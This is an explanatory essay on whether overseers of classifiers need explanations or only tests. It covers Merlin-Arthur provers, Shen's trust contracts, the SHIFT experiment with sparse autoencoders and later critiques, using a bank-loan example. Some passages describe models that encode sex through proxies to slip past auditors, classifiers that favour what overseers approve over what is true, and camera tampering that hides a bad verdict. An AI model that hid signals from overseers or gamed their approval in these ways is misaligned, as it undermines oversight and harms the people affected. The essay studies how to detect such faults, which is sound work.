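The measured error rates are the same in every row, so the guarantee depends heavily on k. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that κ and α stay within moderate limits, but they cannot currently confirm that a dataset has a small κ. In their tests on pairs of handwritten digits, their bound was always below the measured precision, as it should be. It was close when Merlin could select many pixels and much too low when Merlin could select only a few. This is encouraging evidence for the assumptions, but it comes from only one simple dataset.

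Their most relevant experiment for an overseer used census data and a classifier trained to accept only men. Merlin could show Arthur one feature and incurred a penalty for showing sex. Without a soundness requirement, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur discriminated successfully without seeing anyone's sex. When the researchers required soundness of at least 90 per cent, Merlin went back to showing sex. With a larger penalty, Merlin hid it again, but accuracy fell to 45 per cent, so the discrimination stopped working.

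The researchers had removed marital status and relationship from the data because both correlate strongly with sex. When these were included, Merlin could use them to signal a person's sex to Arthur. A sound classifier may therefore still discriminate through a proxy, as a lender could with postcodes. Someone has to recognise the proxy when Merlin shows it. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that the law could require hiring classifiers to have high completeness and soundness, with auditors using their own Morgana. This Morgana would need to be about as powerful as the employer's Merlin.

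### From pixels to concepts

Selecting pixels works badly on large photographs. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) first converts each image into scores for concepts, such as words from picture captions, and then has Merlin and Morgana select from those concepts. In the tests on photographs, Arthur saw 32 concepts per image.

| | ImageNet (1,000 classes): accuracy | ImageNet: soundness | CIFAR-100 (100 classes): accuracy | CIFAR-100: soundness |
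|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.0% | not applicable | 81.5% | not applicable |
| Merlin-Arthur with pixels | 35.1% | 99.7% | 15.3% | 96.3% |
| Merlin-Arthur with concepts | 67.0% | 99.9% | 83.3% | 99.99% |

Concepts make the approach practical, with a nine-point loss of accuracy on ImageNet and no loss on CIFAR-100. The pixel version shows why an auditor should never look at soundness alone, since a classifier that always answered "don't know" would be perfectly sound. Turan and colleagues do not calculate the bound on precision in their experiments. They note that κ and α cannot in general be estimated from data, and that precision is hard to measure when concept scores are continuous, because the same combination of scores rarely occurs twice.

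They also tested whether this training discourages spurious features, using computer-generated scenes in which an irrelevant attribute, such as the colour grey, appeared with one class in the training data but not in the test data. With three classes and no training examples that broke the pattern, accuracy fell by 5.2 points between validation and test, against 3.7 points for a comparable network without Merlin and Morgana. When 5 per cent of the examples broke the pattern, accuracy fell by 0.7 points with Merlin and Morgana and 2.3 points without them. Morgana can penalise a code between Merlin and Arthur, but cannot exploit a spurious feature that always appears with the right class in the training data.

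## Whether an overseer needs explanations when tests are available

An overseer who can have a classifier tested may not need anyone to explain it. The argument that interpretability is dispensable has three premises:

1. People want interpretability for the sake of other things, such as fairness, safety and trust.
2. An evaluator can test for each of these things directly.
3. Interpretability has no further value of its own.

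If all three premises are true, an overseer with good enough tests doesn't need explanations. Critics have mostly disputed the second, though applicants like Clarke have reason to doubt the third.

### Interpretability as a means to an end

The philosopher Maya Krishnan defends a version of this argument in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argues that words like "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so they are hard to use in solving the problems that led people to ask for interpretability. In *EIS II*, the interpretability researcher Stephen Casper quotes her complaint that focusing on interpretability "artificially constrains the solution space", because it treats one possible solution as if it were the problem. On this view, a bank worried about discrimination should ask how to find and remove it. An explanation might help, but so might comparing approval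 rates or examining the training data.

Casper makes the same point with a parable about a real fault. In 2015, a Google image program labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. In the parable, Alice studies the network's internal workings and publishes a detailed hypothesis with five types of evidence. When another researcher edits the network based on her hypothesis, it starts to label many gorillas as human. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contain very few photographs of Black people. He adds more, retrains the network and mostly fixes the fault. Casper concludes that interpretability tools are "entirely fungible" with other ways of describing, evaluating and debugging a model, and that people should judge them by the same standards.

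The parable is weak evidence by itself, because Casper decides who succeeds in it. A commenter on the essay points out that Google's actual remedy, at least as of 2018, was to stop the program from labelling anything as a gorilla. But the general view is sensible, and people who value interpretability can accept it. Barez, Haklay and colleagues, for instance, propose to judge interpretability research by whether its findings lead to concrete decisions outside the field. Even when explanations are judged against tests, they may be more useful in some cases.

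### Trusting a model by running it

The second premise gets its fullest defence from Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*. Shen treats a classifier as a fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input, and argues that trusting it means trusting it to do something in particular. He calls this a contract. It consists of a population of inputs, some measurements of the classifier's behaviour, and a rule for deciding whether the results count as success. The bank's contract might cover next year's applicants and require an error rate below 12 per cent and an approval ratio above 0.8. If B stands for all the evidence about the classifier's behaviour, its trustworthiness is

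$$P(\text{the classifier fulfils the contract} \mid B).$$

Shen then ranks the kinds of access a person may have:

| Level | Access | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Doesn't know the model exists | An applicant who thinks a person decided |
| 1 | Knows about it but can hardly run it | An applicant with one refusal letter |
| 2 | Can run it at will | An auditor who can send any application |
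| 3 | Can also see how it works | A committee that can read the rule |

Shen argues that level 2 is enough to evaluate trust, because a person who can run the model on any input can measure any behaviour the contract mentions. Interpretability, which needs level 3, is therefore unnecessary, and it is often insufficient too. Software engineers test complex programs even after reading the code, and for some programs, nobody can answer certain questions about their behaviour without running them. Shen also points out that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work.

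The proof of sufficiency follows directly from the definitions, since a contract can mention only what one can compute from the model's behaviour. The proof also assumes that the auditor can tell good behaviour from bad. An auditor who runs classifiers A and B on Clarke's application will find that A approves it and B declines it, but won't know whether Clarke would repay.

Shen argues that an evaluator with clear measurements and plenty of cases from the right population can estimate the classifier's performance directly. Otherwise the evaluator has to infer it from other evidence, which Shen allows to include explanations. In one of his examples, an analysis reveals that an image classifier recognises chocolate sauce by the presence of a spoon, so it will probably mislabel pictures of spoons without sauce. He grants that testing may take enormous effort, and that explanations can save a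 great deal of data and help when the contract is vague. Interpretability could therefore be unnecessary, as he concludes, and still be the easiest way to find some faults.

### Goals that nobody has fully stated

Doshi-Velez and Kim agree that a system needs no explanation if its mistakes have no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use thoroughly enough to trust it. Their examples are ad servers, postal sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. In other cases, they argue, the need for explanation comes from *incompleteness*, meaning that nobody has written down everything the system should do.

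Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how far off an estimate of a missile's position is likely to be, but they can't do the same for a requirement that nobody has thought of. A medical program might choose treatments that control cholesterol well without accounting for whether patients will keep taking them. A bank might protect applicants from the forms of discrimination it knows about but overlook another. Doshi-Velez and Kim see explanations as one way to reveal such gaps.

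Suppose the bank tests accuracy and compares approval rates by sex and race. These tests weren't designed to check how B treats engineers who move to cheap districts. But a committee member who reads in an explanation that B bases its decisions on district may think of someone like Clarke and ask for a test of such cases.

Shen responds that people should work harder to state their goals in measurable terms. This is good advice for goals that people already have in mind, and once the committee has thought of Clarke, a test will show how B treats such applicants. The remaining dispute is about how an overseer finds out which tests to run. Explanations could in principle help a lot with this, but in the experiments on saliency maps, people seldom noticed faults they had not been warned about. The best example of an explanation that exposed an unsuspected fault is still the rule about asthma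 and pneumonia, which came from a readable model. The incompleteness argument therefore supports using readable models more strongly than it supports explaining opaque ones afterwards.

### Reasons that an applicant can dispute

Applicants might need explanations even if a complete set of tests were available. If B passed every fairness test, Clarke would still want to know why the bank had refused the loan and whether the reason was good enough. Test results about groups wouldn't answer either question. On this view, explanations let people contest decisions about themselves, a benefit that the third premise leaves out.

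Whether explanations do this depends on the kind of explanation. John-Mathews (2021), in *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, asked 800 people to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan. The applicant's details came from a real woman in a German credit dataset, whom the algorithm would have accepted if she had been a man. The algorithm used the applicant's sex for only half the participants. Some participants saw the points the algorithm gave for each detail. Others saw each detail's share of the decision, as a Shapley value, and others saw counterfactuals, which gave the loan amount and duration that would have led to approval. The table shows how many participants wrote a critical comment about the decision.

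| Explanation | Sexist decision | Decision that ignored sex |
|---|---|---|
| Points for each detail | 51% | 35% |
| Shapley values | 55% | 44% |
| Counterfactuals | 38% | 39% |

With the points, people criticised the sexist decision significantly more often. With Shapley values, the difference in comments could be due to chance, but people also rated the sexist decision as less fair and trusted it less. Counterfactuals made no difference because they mentioned only things the applicant could change, which excludes sex.

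Among people who received no explanation of the sexist decision, 55 per cent criticised it, so the counterfactuals made people less critical than no explanation did. John-Mathews infers that a lender who chooses explanations by how well customers receive them will tend to choose ones that hide discrimination. The participants were only imagining a refusal, and writing a comment is much easier than making a complaint. Still, the result suggests that a general right to an explanation would not help Clarke much. A useful rule would require the explanation to include specific information, such as any protected characteristic that affected the result.

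Satisfying Clarke's interest in reasons also doesn't require looking inside the classifier. An auditor with level 2 access could resubmit the application with a different district, see the answer change and tell Clarke. This would be both a test and a counterfactual explanation, which supports Casper's view that the two are hard to separate.

### Two classifiers that agree on all the labelled data

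Every test so far needs inputs on which a good classifier and a bad one behave differently, and usually the right answers for those inputs. Samuel Marks, another interpretability researcher, has proposed a problem in which both are missing. He thinks researchers should use problems like this to show that interpretability is useful. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* argues that standard machine-learning methods are better for problems people can readily detect from behaviour. According to *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, solving a problem that nobody else can solve, even a toy one, is evidence that a researcher's insights are real.

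Marks calls the problem *discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers*. Let D be the full range of cases the classifiers will meet, and let Dₐ be the part of it from which the labelled data come. Two classifiers C₁ and C₂ are behaviourally identical on Dₐ if

$$C_1(x) = C_2(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } D_a.$$

One of them reaches its answers in the intended way and the other does not. The overseer has to say which will be more accurate on D, and may examine their internal activity as well as their answers. The problem has two forms:

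- In the *strict* form, the overseer has no inputs for the task from outside Dₐ.
- In the *relaxed* form, the overseer has such inputs but not the right answers to them.

In both forms, the overseer may use data collected for other purposes but never has a labelled case on which the two classifiers disagree.

Classifiers A and B fit this description if we imagine them as networks that nobody can simply read. Dₐ is the population behind the bank's 1,000 test applications, on which A and B always agree. In the strict form, the bank has only applications from Dₐ. In the relaxed form, it also has Clarke's and Doyle's applications, but doesn't know whether either applicant would repay. A lender is normally in this position with applicants it has refused.

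For loans, the strict form is largely artificial if someone already suspects that districts matter, because an evaluator could invent an application like Clarke's. But the evaluator also needs to know the right answer for the invented input. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) mentions a worrying case in which that answer may be unavailable. Developers train advanced language models partly on human approval. On tasks that people can judge well, "what the overseer approves" and "what is actually desirable" predict the training labels equally well. On harder tasks the two may differ, and people may be unable to say which outputs are good.

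### Finding readable parts inside a network

Marks and colleagues tried to solve a simple instance of the strict problem by examining a language model's internal features. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers called activations. A single number in such a list, or neuron, usually responds to several unrelated things, so it is hard to say what it represents. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary:

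$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here x is the list of activations, vᵢ is the pattern of numbers for dictionary item i, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that item is present. The constant b is the same for every text, and ε(x) is the part of x that the dictionary does not capture. Training penalises both a large ε and a large total of the fᵢ, so most of the fᵢ are zero for any given text. The activations for "she works on a burns ward" might be mostly the sum of an item for female pronouns and an item for hospitals.

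These items are features the classifier can use. They have no names, so a person has to work out what each one represents from the texts that activate it. The dictionaries that Marks and colleagues trained had 64 times as many features as the original lists had numbers, but still missed 1 to 15 per cent of the variation in the activations.

### The SHIFT experiment

The experiment used short professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. For training, Marks and colleagues selected only male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted profession perfectly. They kept a balanced set, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, to measure the results. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model.

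The training data gave no reason to prefer profession to gender, and the classifier mostly learned gender. On the balanced set, its answers matched the person's gender 87 per cent of the time and their profession only 62 per cent of the time. The researchers' method, SHIFT, tries to discover and correct this without using the balanced set:

1. Estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's success on the training data. The measure is the change in the classifier's loss when the feature is set to zero. If the probability it gives to the correct label drops from 0.9 to 0.6, for example, the loss −log p rises from 0.11 to 0.51, so the feature's effect is 0.40. For speed, the researchers used an approximation to this calculation. It left 67 features above their threshold.
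2. Have a person inspect each of these features. The researchers looked at the passages of general text in which it was most active and at the words it made the model more likely to produce. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, many of them because they concerned gender.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the original biased data with those features still switched off.

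The table gives percentages on the balanced set. The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession had the lowest accuracy.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After retraining as well | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

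A perfect profession classifier would match gender 50 per cent of the time on this set, so SHIFT almost eliminated the reliance on gender. The corrected classifier did about as well as one trained on the balanced data, although its own training data contained no male nurses. The procedure depended on the dictionary. When the researchers tried it with neurons instead, they could interpret almost none of them and gave up. Even when they used the balanced set to choose the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender, removing those neurons raised accuracy only to 75.5 per cent.

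An overseer could have stopped after the second step and rejected the classifier. That 55 of its 67 most influential features have nothing to do with the task is a good reason to reject it, and doing so would have been right. The remaining steps repair the classifier instead. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* answers people who call interpretability mere analysis by pointing out that the best techniques can directly improve models, and SHIFT is a clear example.

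The experiment is weaker evidence about rejecting a classifier than about repairing one. It included only the faulty classifier, so it doesn't show how many features the same people would have called irrelevant in a sound one. The people who judged the features had also designed the experiment, and they knew that gender was the unwanted signal.

### Automating the judge and speeding up the search

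A person who had to read dozens of features for every classifier would soon become a bottleneck. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instead. Given five passages and five words for each feature, the model rated the feature's relation to each concept from 0 to 4. The researchers compared these ratings with their own on 60 examples, using a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. After they adjusted the instructions, agreement was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. This is moderate at best, and the scores may be too high because the researchers had used the same examples to improve the instructions. The model typically erred by rating related features as unrelated.

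Their main purpose was to compare sparse autoencoders, so they turned SHIFT into a score:

$$S = \frac{\text{accuracy after removal} - \text{original accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with balanced training} - \text{original accuracy}}$$

The original experiment would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86, before retraining. Karvonen and colleagues found that newer types of autoencoder did better than the type Marks and colleagues had used, and that one good autoencoder could replace the many in the original experiment. They got similar results with Amazon product reviews.

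The search for influential features can also be much faster. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced CircuitLasso, which uses a lasso to select the few features at one layer that best predict the label. A person then removes those related to gender, as before. Yin, Wei and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-70M and two larger models from Google. The table gives profession accuracy on the balanced set, with the worst group's accuracy in brackets.

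| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 (24.4) | 69.6 (4.1) | 70.8 (23.4) |
| SHIFT | 88.5 (76.0) | 72.8 (43.7) | 77.1 (67.9) |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1 (89.0) | 94.2 (92.4) | 96.0 (90.3) |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5 (75.8) | 77.5 (50.5) | 81.5 (69.8) |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 94.2 (88.7) | 95.1 (92.9) | 96.9 (91.5) |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 (67.7) | 90.1 (86.8) | 94.7 (91.5) |

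On the largest model, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds and SHIFT took 908. These times exclude reading the features, which probably takes far longer. CircuitLasso saves less time on that step, with 59 features to read compared with 71 for SHIFT.

The fourth step, retraining, looks much less optional in the Gemma results. On the smaller Gemma model, removing features eliminated the unwanted signal, reducing the match with gender from 79.5 to 51.6 per cent. But it raised profession accuracy only from 69.6 to 72.8 per cent, and nearly all the improvement in accuracy came from retraining.

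The last row shows a rival method that doesn't use sparse autoencoders. The classifier's only input is how closely a text matches a list of chosen concepts. This method scored about ten points lower than retrained SHIFT on Pythia but only about one point lower on the largest model, where it did slightly better than retrained SHIFT on the worst group.

### Simpler methods that do as well

More damaging evidence came in 2025. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased biographies before training produces an unbiased classifier. Its accuracy was 93.7 per cent overall and 89.2 per cent for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. The result depended on which layer of Pythia the classifier used, and was 86.5 per cent at the layer from the original experiment.

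The same work found that SHIFT depended heavily on individual words. Ten of the 55 removed features came from the model's first stage, before it has combined words into anything more complex. Removing only those ten gave 85.6 per cent accuracy overall and 72.3 per cent for the worst group, compared with 84 and 58.5 per cent when only the other 45 were removed. The post concludes that the biographies are too easy a test, but says this does not make SHIFT a bad method.

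SHIFT still has one advantage over deleting gendered words, which requires someone to already suspect gender. SHIFT presents a list of influential features to a person who may suspect nothing. This advantage matters a great deal to an overseer, but the experiment did not test it because the researchers knew about gender from the start. SHIFT may also have worked only because it amounted to deleting words, in which case it would fail wherever deleting words fails. Only experiments on harder tasks can settle this.

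Other studies compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) at first found sparse autoencoders promising for identifying spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but then got similar results with simpler methods. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels describe a pattern in which promising results disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong alternative. They add that earlier successes, including SHIFT, each rested on a single detailed example and that the comparisons varied in rigour. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of user requests. Partly for this reason, the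 team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

These results weaken the case for sparse autoencoders more than the case for examining a model's internals, since linear probes also read internal activations. However, a probe normally needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, and in the strict problem the overseer has no examples that separate the desired signal from the unwanted one. The results therefore lower confidence that sparse autoencoders offer a special advantage, but they don't show that behavioural tests could have been enough.

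### Can a person tell which features are irrelevant?

The researchers used no additional labels and no further biographies from the dataset for SHIFT, but in its second step they interpreted features with general text from the Pile, a large public collection. Such text surely mentions male nurses and female professors, on whom a gender classifier and a profession classifier would disagree, so one could argue that SHIFT solved something closer to the relaxed problem. However, the researchers could probably have interpreted the features almost as well from the training biographies alone. A feature that is active on "she" and "her" is easy to recognise. Those biographies could not rule out that it responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but this would be a strange thing for a model to learn.

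The objection is stronger for a bank. Anyone can get general text, and it contains many clues about what a word-related feature means. But an internal feature of a loan network may be active for a thousand applicants who have nothing obvious in common. As with the unexplained input V12, the bank could then measure the feature but couldn't say whether a lender should use it.

A harder problem arises when the desired and undesired features look alike. Suppose two classifiers judge whether statements are true, one by what is true and the other by what well-informed people believe. They agree on every statement that people can check. If a sparse autoencoder finds an influential feature in each, a researcher who looks at the statements that activate these features will think the statements are true in both cases, because the researcher shares people's beliefs, including the mistaken ones. Telling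 the features apart is then as hard as telling the classifiers apart. A lender could face a version of this problem if it trained a classifier on its officers' past decisions, since the features "can afford the loan" and "looks to an officer like someone who can afford the loan" would be active for almost the same people.

One reply is to interpret features by how they interact with other features, not just by the texts that activate them. Another is to look for features that only the bad classifier would need. For example, if the label a classifier gives a statement depends on how clever the person asking seems, something is wrong with the classifier, even if nobody can identify the feature for truth.

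The second approach is most promising when the bad classifier has to depend on something conspicuous. Suppose a program judges from sensor data whether the contents of a vault are safe. A good version bases its verdict on what has happened to the contents, and a bad one on what the cameras will show. They agree unless someone tampers with the cameras. An overseer would need to check only whether the verdict depends on features concerning the cameras, which should be easier than recognising a feature for safety itself. This is plausible, but as of early 2025 the critics of the biography experiment knew of no research that had separated concepts of this kind, such as correctness and flattery in models that score other models' answers.

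### Evidence that convinces other people

An overseer may also have to persuade a board, a court or the public. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that, for advanced AI systems with dangerous aims, evidence from a model's internals is unlikely to be enough for this. If an interpretability method indicated that such a system was planning harm, but nobody could point to a harmful action they understood, the people in charge would probably not take expensive measures such as withdrawing it. Doing so would mean trusting an unfamiliar method over what they could see.

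This seems too pessimistic for ordinary classifiers. For example, the settlement with the student lender Earnest banned it from using a college's average default rate in its models. But that variable is easy to understand, and the state had also alleged racial disparities in the results. A report that feature 20,431 of a network is "probably about districts" would be far less persuasive.

Redwood Research still sees uses for internal evidence. It can lead investigators to an input on which the model does something plainly wrong, or support one interpretation of behaviour they have already seen. It can also change the precautions taken by those who do find it convincing. The first use would suit the bank. An analyst who found that B had a feature for districts could write an application like Clarke's and show the board the refusal, without having to explain what a sparse autoencoder is.

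This works because the board can see that refusing Clarke is a mistake. With the two classifiers that judge statements, an analyst could show people a statement that the classifiers label differently, but those people would choose the classifier whose label matches what they already believe.
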